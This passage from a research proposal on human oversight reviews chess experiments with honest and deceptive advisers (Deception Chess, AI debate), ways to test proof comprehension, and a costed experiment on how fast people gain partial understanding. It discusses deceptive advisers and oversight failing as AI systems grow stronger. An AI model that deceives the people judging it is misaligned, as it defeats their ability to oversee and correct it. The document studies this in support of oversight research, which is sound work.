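Chess meets most of Irving and Askell's conditions, because we can check the answers with programs that play far better than any person. In *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020) proposed building two kinds of chess oracle (a program that can only give advice), a friendly one designed to help the player win and a hostile one designed to make the player lose. The player gets one at random and knows the odds, but not which one it is.

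Suppose a player wins 50% of games alone, 90% by always obeying a friendly oracle and 10% by always obeying a hostile one. If 30% of oracles are friendly, a player who always obeys wins 34% of the time and would do better to ignore the advice. A player who listens and wins more than 50% must be telling good advice from bad at least some of the time. Researchers could lower the share of friendly oracles until listening stopped helping. Miller and colleagues would consider it a worse result if that happened at 40% than at 20%.

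They also suggest that players choose a move before seeing the advice, then either keep it or switch to a move the oracle proposed. This shows whether the advice changed the player's choice. A player who is already losing badly might follow any advice, so researchers would have to track how well the player was doing at each move.

Zane, a writer on LessWrong, organised a small human version in 2023 and described the first game in *Deception Chess*. The player had one honest adviser and two dishonest ones, all much stronger than he was, and played against a computer program of intermediate strength. He won after about two and a half hours, but thought there was a 70% chance that one of the dishonest advisers was the honest one. He said that judging the suggested moves was much easier than finding good moves himself.

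By Zane's rough estimates of their ratings, the player would have won about one game in eleven against this opponent without help, so the win is some evidence that the advice did more good than harm. But the estimates are uncertain, and the program made several poor moves. In a second game, a newcomer to chess struggled with the notation and the clock, and lost. Zane never organised a third game, and one win in two is compatible with true success rates from about 1% to 99%.

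*AI debate*, a related exercise, let readers question two advisers about a position, with one person writing the replies for both. One reader put about 75% on the deceptive adviser being trustworthy, then wrote after seeing the answer that he had been far too confident. In another position, readers found the advisers' lines of play too long to follow, and the organiser admitted that the two moves were similar in quality. A good test needs pairs in which one option is much worse, even if that is hard to see.

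### Telling the better of two engines

A reader of Zane's project suggested leaving out deception at first, and even explanations. The aim would be to find out when a player can tell which of two chess engines is better without having them play each other.

The player would first play many games with advice from an engine of about their own strength, then with advice from stronger engines. These games would give the player a rating with each adviser. The player would then get advice from two engines without knowing which was which. In one version of the test, they would see only each engine's best move and its score. In another, they could also look at the expected continuations, and in a third, they could use the engines however they liked.

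A player who can tell the engines apart should do almost as well as with the better one alone. One who can't will have to guess, and should do worse. Guessing should put the player about halfway between the two ratings if every move matters a little, but close to the lower one if a single blunder usually decides the game.

The experimenter can vary the gap between the engines separately from how far both are above the player. An engine rated 300 points above another should score about 85% against it, whether the two are rated 1,800 and 2,100 or 2,900 and 3,200. The player may find the second pair much harder to tell apart, or may be unable to tell such strong engines apart at any gap. They might even prefer the worse engine because its reasoning is closer to their own. An overseer who has to choose between two AI systems more capable than themselves is in a similar position.

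The gap in ability between the expert and the person trying to follow the reasoning probably matters. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) concludes that the sequences engines recommend are often too difficult for most players, particularly non-experts. AI overseers have a similar problem. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Engels and colleagues found that oversight became less successful in all four games they tested as the supervised system grew stronger.

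A single move is weak evidence of which engine is better. If a game were the sum of 30 equally important, independent moves, an engine that wins 85% of games would have the better move only about 57% of the time. Even a perfect judge of moves would therefore have to see many of them to identify the better engine. A whole game is stronger evidence but takes longer. At 20 minutes a game, 100 games would take 33 hours for each pair of engines, and a player's rating would still be uncertain by about 35 points either way.

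A quicker test would be to show players positions where the engines disagree and have a stronger engine mark their choices. The players in Lebanon who couldn't tell a master's answers from a casual player's saw only the answers, so it would be useful to know whether seeing continuations as well helps. Recruiting seems manageable, since *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026), a study of computer help during games, recruited 20 players by advertising at local chess clubs.

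### How to test whether someone understands a proof

Chess players can show that they recognise a good move without explaining it. To test understanding of an argument, researchers need questions about the reasoning itself, and they have developed these most carefully for mathematical proofs. *An assessment model for proof comprehension in undergraduate mathematics* (Mejia-Ramos, Fuller and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes seven kinds of question. The first three in the table below are about particular lines, and the rest are about the proof as a whole.

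The examples refer to a short proof that there are infinitely many primes. Take any finite list of primes, multiply them together and add 1. Dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1, so none of them divides it. But every whole number above 1 has a prime factor, so at least one prime is missing from the list.

| What the question tests | Example |
|---|---|
| Meaning of terms | What is a prime number? |
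| Logical status of statements | Does the proof assume that the list contains every prime? |
| Justification of claims | Why does no prime on the list divide the new number? |
| Main idea | Which of these sentences best summarises the proof? |
| Parts of the proof | Why does the proof need the fact that every whole number above 1 has a prime factor? |
| Transfer to another problem | Could a similar method show that infinitely many primes have the form 4k + 3? |
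| Use of examples | Which missing prime does the proof find for the list 3, 5? |

Readers can sometimes answer such questions by matching symbols. Mejia-Ramos and colleagues suggest changing the proof and asking why it no longer works. For instance, if the proof added 2 instead of 1, the list 2, 3 would give 2 × 3 + 2 = 8, whose only prime factor is already on the list.

The same method can produce matched pairs for a discrimination task. A flawed version of the proof might differ from the original only in claiming that the new number is always prime. A quick check with small examples won't expose the flaw, because the lists (2), (2, 3), (2, 3, 5) and so on give a prime the first five times. The sixth list gives 30,031, which is 59 × 509.

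Bickerton and Sangwin (2020), in *Practical Online Assessment of Mathematical Proof*, describe how Mejia-Ramos and colleagues later turned their questions into multiple-choice tests. Twelve students answered open questions, and their answers supplied the options. Experts reviewed the questions, and 12 more students thought aloud as they answered them. About 200 students then took the test, and their results showed which questions failed to separate stronger from weaker students. Finally, the researchers interviewed another 12 students to check that the shortened test measured understanding.

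Without this work, a test may well be too easy. Bickerton and Sangwin gave first-year students a simpler test about a proof that every bounded, increasing sequence has a limit. About 89% identified the line that uses the assumption that the sequence is increasing, but that line contains the word "increasing", so they could have found it without following the argument. *Proof comprehension questions* (2021), a post on a University of Edinburgh blog, reports an average of around 75% in a third-year course, on questions the students found quite hard.

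In their experiment on self-explanation, Hodds and colleagues asked two questions about each of the seven kinds of understanding, and found that students who did well on one kind tended to do well on the others. This doesn't show that a beginner needs the same number of hours to reach each kind. Students who spent longer on the proof also scored higher, with a correlation of 0.44, but they chose how long to study, and more able or more motivated students may have kept going for longer. To measure what an hour of study adds, researchers have to assign the hours at random.

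### One full experiment

The experiment would use one argument from each of four fields, chosen so that researchers can establish which version is right:

- In mathematics, a proof that a proof assistant has checked.
- In computer security, a program whose weakness an attack can demonstrate.
- In chess, a long-term plan that a strong engine can test.
- In medical statistics, an analysis of simulated data, for which the researchers set the true effect themselves.

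Each argument should take a newcomer about 100 hours to master. Pilot learners would have to confirm this. Specialists would also take the tests, to show what score full understanding produces. Everyone else would start with a test of background knowledge, and we would then randomly assign each person to one of six groups in one field.

| Group | People per field | Hours of study | Tests during the course |
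|---|---|---|---|
| No study | 30 | 0 | No |
| Short course | 30 | 2 | No |
| Medium course | 30 | 8 | No |
| Long course | 60 | 32 | For half the group |
| Tests only | 30 | 0 | Yes |
| AI tutor | 30 | 8 | No |

The two-hour group should get a course written for two hours, not the first two hours of the long course, which may cover only definitions. A good short course would give the main idea and show where errors are most likely. Learners on the long course would take a short test every two hours, so researchers could also see whether the short course teaches more than the first two hours of the long one.

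At the end, everybody would take tests at all five levels of understanding, with questions they had not seen before:

1. To test restating, people would write a summary of the argument. Davies (2020), in *Comparative Judgment and Proof*, scored summaries of a proof by having judges repeatedly compare two of them, and found the results reliable.
2. To test whether people can answer questions about the argument, researchers would use the seven kinds of question about proofs. In the other fields they could follow Bass, Drits-Esser and Stark (2016), in *A Primer for Developing Measures of Science Content Knowledge*, a step-by-step guide to writing such tests.
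3. The discrimination task would consist of 40 pairs, each with a sound and a flawed version of the same passage. Fagan (2019), in *Assessing ITP Students' Validating Ability*, built a multiple-choice test of whether students can judge proofs, after surveying 228 mathematicians about common faults. Half the flaws should be honest mistakes of this sort, and specialists should write the other half to escape notice.
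4. To test application, people would use the idea in a new case. Carro and colleagues tried something similar by asking some judges about a different claim from the one they had seen debated. Accuracy rose from 51% to 58%, a difference that chance could easily explain.
5. To test production, people would construct a short new argument of the same type, which specialists would mark without knowing how long the writer had studied.

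In the discrimination task, people would also estimate how likely each of their choices was to be right. Some pairs should be about a single step and others about the whole argument, because the chain calculation implies that people may understand most steps long before they can follow all of them.

The AI tutor group would study for eight hours with a current language model and take the final tests without it. The model must not have seen the test questions. If this group did as well as the 32-hour group, poor explanation would account for much of the time learners now need.

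### What one person's score can show

If someone has a chance p of getting each of n items right, the standard error of their score is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a person who guesses on 40 two-choice items, that is 7.9 percentage points. A learner who rises from 50% to 80% between two such tests has improved by about three times the standard error of the difference, so the improvement would usually be detectable. A rise from 50% to 60% is smaller than the standard error of the difference, which is 11 points, so it would be indistinguishable from chance variation.

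Comparing groups gives much clearer results. Suppose people's true scores after the same amount of study have a standard deviation of 10 points. The difference between the average scores of two groups of 30 then has a standard error of about 3.3 points, which falls to 1.6 when researchers combine all four fields.

Group averages can't show whether individuals leap, however. For that, half of the people on the long course would judge ten new pairs after every two hours of study, which adds up to 160 answers each. Researchers would compare three models of each learner's chance of being right after t hours. All three have the form

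p(t) = 0.5 + (c − 0.5) × u(t)

where c is the highest score the learner would reach and u(t) is the learner's understanding, from 0 to 1.

- In the smooth model, u(t) = 1 − exp(−t/s), where a larger s means slower learning.
- In the bent model, u(t) stays at 0 until some hour k and then rises in a straight line until it reaches 1.
- In the step model, u(t) is 0 before hour k and 1 afterwards.

The more flexible model will usually fit the data better even when it is wrong, so the researchers would fit each model to three-quarters of a person's answers and use it to predict the rest. A model's score is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to those remaining answers, so higher probabilities mean a better score.

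One learner rarely provides enough evidence to distinguish a sudden leap from steady improvement. Suppose a learner leaps from 50% to 80% halfway through the course. Even if the researchers knew the size and time of the leap, all 160 answers would typically give odds of only about 8 to 1 for the leap over the best-fitting straight line. Ten such learners would give odds of about a billion to one, because odds from independent people multiply. The actual evidence would be weaker, since the researchers have to estimate when each person leapt and how far. They should simulate the experiment beforehand to find out how many learners they need.

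### What each answer predicts

The next table applies the report's example curves to an argument that takes 100 hours, with every number of hours divided by ten. In the last row, each person in a group jumps from guessing to a perfect score at a random time in the first 40 hours.

| Pattern of learning | Average after 2 hours | After 8 hours | After 32 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early gains | 55% | 66% | 90% |
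| S-shaped | 50% | 50% | 55% |
| Sudden leaps at different times | 53% | 60% | 90% |

The S-shaped curve is easy to tell from the others after eight hours. Early gains and sudden leaps have similar average scores but different spreads. With sudden leaps, about a fifth of the eight-hour group would have nearly perfect scores and the rest would be close to 50%, while early gains would put most people near 66%.

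If the argument took 1,000 hours to master, learners would average 57% after 32 hours of study with early gains and 50% with the S-shaped curve. Researchers could still detect that difference by combining the groups, but not from any individual's record. The experiment also can't distinguish an S-shaped curve from a single step at hour 50. If scores barely moved, the researchers would need to pay some learners to continue to 100 hours.

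The researchers should publish their rules for interpreting the results before they collect any data. They could use the following rules, with progress measured from the guessing score to the specialists' score:

- Partial understanding is cheap if the eight-hour group covers at least a quarter of the distance. These learners would have spent about 8% of the full time.
- It is expensive if even the 32-hour group covers less than a quarter.
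- If only the 32-hour group gets that far, the result supports neither answer, because understanding would be roughly in proportion to study or somewhat below it.
- Study time has a threshold if the bent or step model predicts the held-out answers better than the smooth model in at least three of the four fields.
- Background knowledge has a threshold if people below some score on the first test gain almost nothing from study and people above it gain much more. Broken-line regression can locate the bend, but only a second, randomised experiment could show that the missing background is the cause.
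- People know what they have understood if they are right about 90% of the time when they say they are 90% sure.

The one-quarter standard is arbitrary, and tasks that require near-expert judgment would need a higher one. The rules should apply to each level of understanding separately, because answering questions might well take little effort even if spotting deliberately hidden flaws takes a lot.

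### Hours and cost

The experiment needs 840 people, 210 in each field. Together they would study for 9,840 hours. The final tests would take each person about three hours, or 2,520 hours in total, and the tests during the course would add 1,920. Paying participants £15 an hour for these 14,280 hours would cost about £214,000. For comparison, Hodds and colleagues paid students £8 for a session of 20 to 55 minutes.

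Writing the questions would also be expensive. Each field needs 200 matched pairs, or 800 in all. If a specialist and a checker together spent three hours on each pair at £60 an hour, the pairs would cost £144,000. Two researchers for two years might cost another £240,000, bringing the total to about £600,000. These rates are rough guesses, but existing grants could cover the total. In 2025, AISI's Alignment Project awarded grants of £50,000 to £1 million. A pilot in one field would cost much less and would show whether people are willing to finish the course.

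### What could go wrong

People who make little progress will be tempted to quit. Suppose that half of the 32-hour group would end at 50% and the other half at 80%, for an average of 65%. If half of the lower scorers quit early, the remaining people would average 70%, and the course would look more effective than it was. The researchers could reduce this problem by paying participants most of the money at the end and by offering to pay those who quit to take the final test. They should then count everyone in the group to which they were randomly assigned.

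People may also improve just from taking the tests. Someone who has judged 160 pairs may have learned what a planted flaw looks like without understanding the subject any better. We can check for this by measuring whether the group that takes tests but never studies improves, and by comparing the half of the 32-hour group that skips the tests during the course with the half that takes them. Recchia and colleagues also call for more rigorous baselines in research on oversight. Carro and colleagues avoided the problem by letting each person judge only one debate, but an experiment that follows individuals over time has to test them repeatedly.

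Items that are too easy would make partial understanding look easier to gain than it is. If the sound versions tend to be longer or better written, people can pick them without following the argument. Before the main experiment, researchers should show every pair to people who have never studied the subject, and replace any pair they judge correctly much more than half the time. The tests also need a range of difficulty, because very hard items would hide real progress.

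Volunteers may also start out knowing less than most people who oversee AI systems. The background test would show whether better-prepared volunteers learn faster, but few are likely to know as much as a professional engineer.

The hardest problem is that many important questions have no answer key, and agreement among experts is a poor substitute. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) reports on 15 experts who predicted which of two versions of a web page had done better in a real trial. They agreed with one another much more than they would have by chance, but their majority verdict was right in only 24 of 50 cases. If researchers had used that verdict as the answer key, students who learned the experts' rules of thumb would have seemed to improve as they studied, even though their predictions of the trial results stayed no better than chance.

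Even when nobody knows whether an economic forecast or a military plan is right, researchers can test people with a matched pair, the original and a copy with a necessary step removed. The researchers know the copy is worse, as long as the step really was necessary. This can test whether people notice planted flaws, but not whether they would find flaws that every expert has missed.
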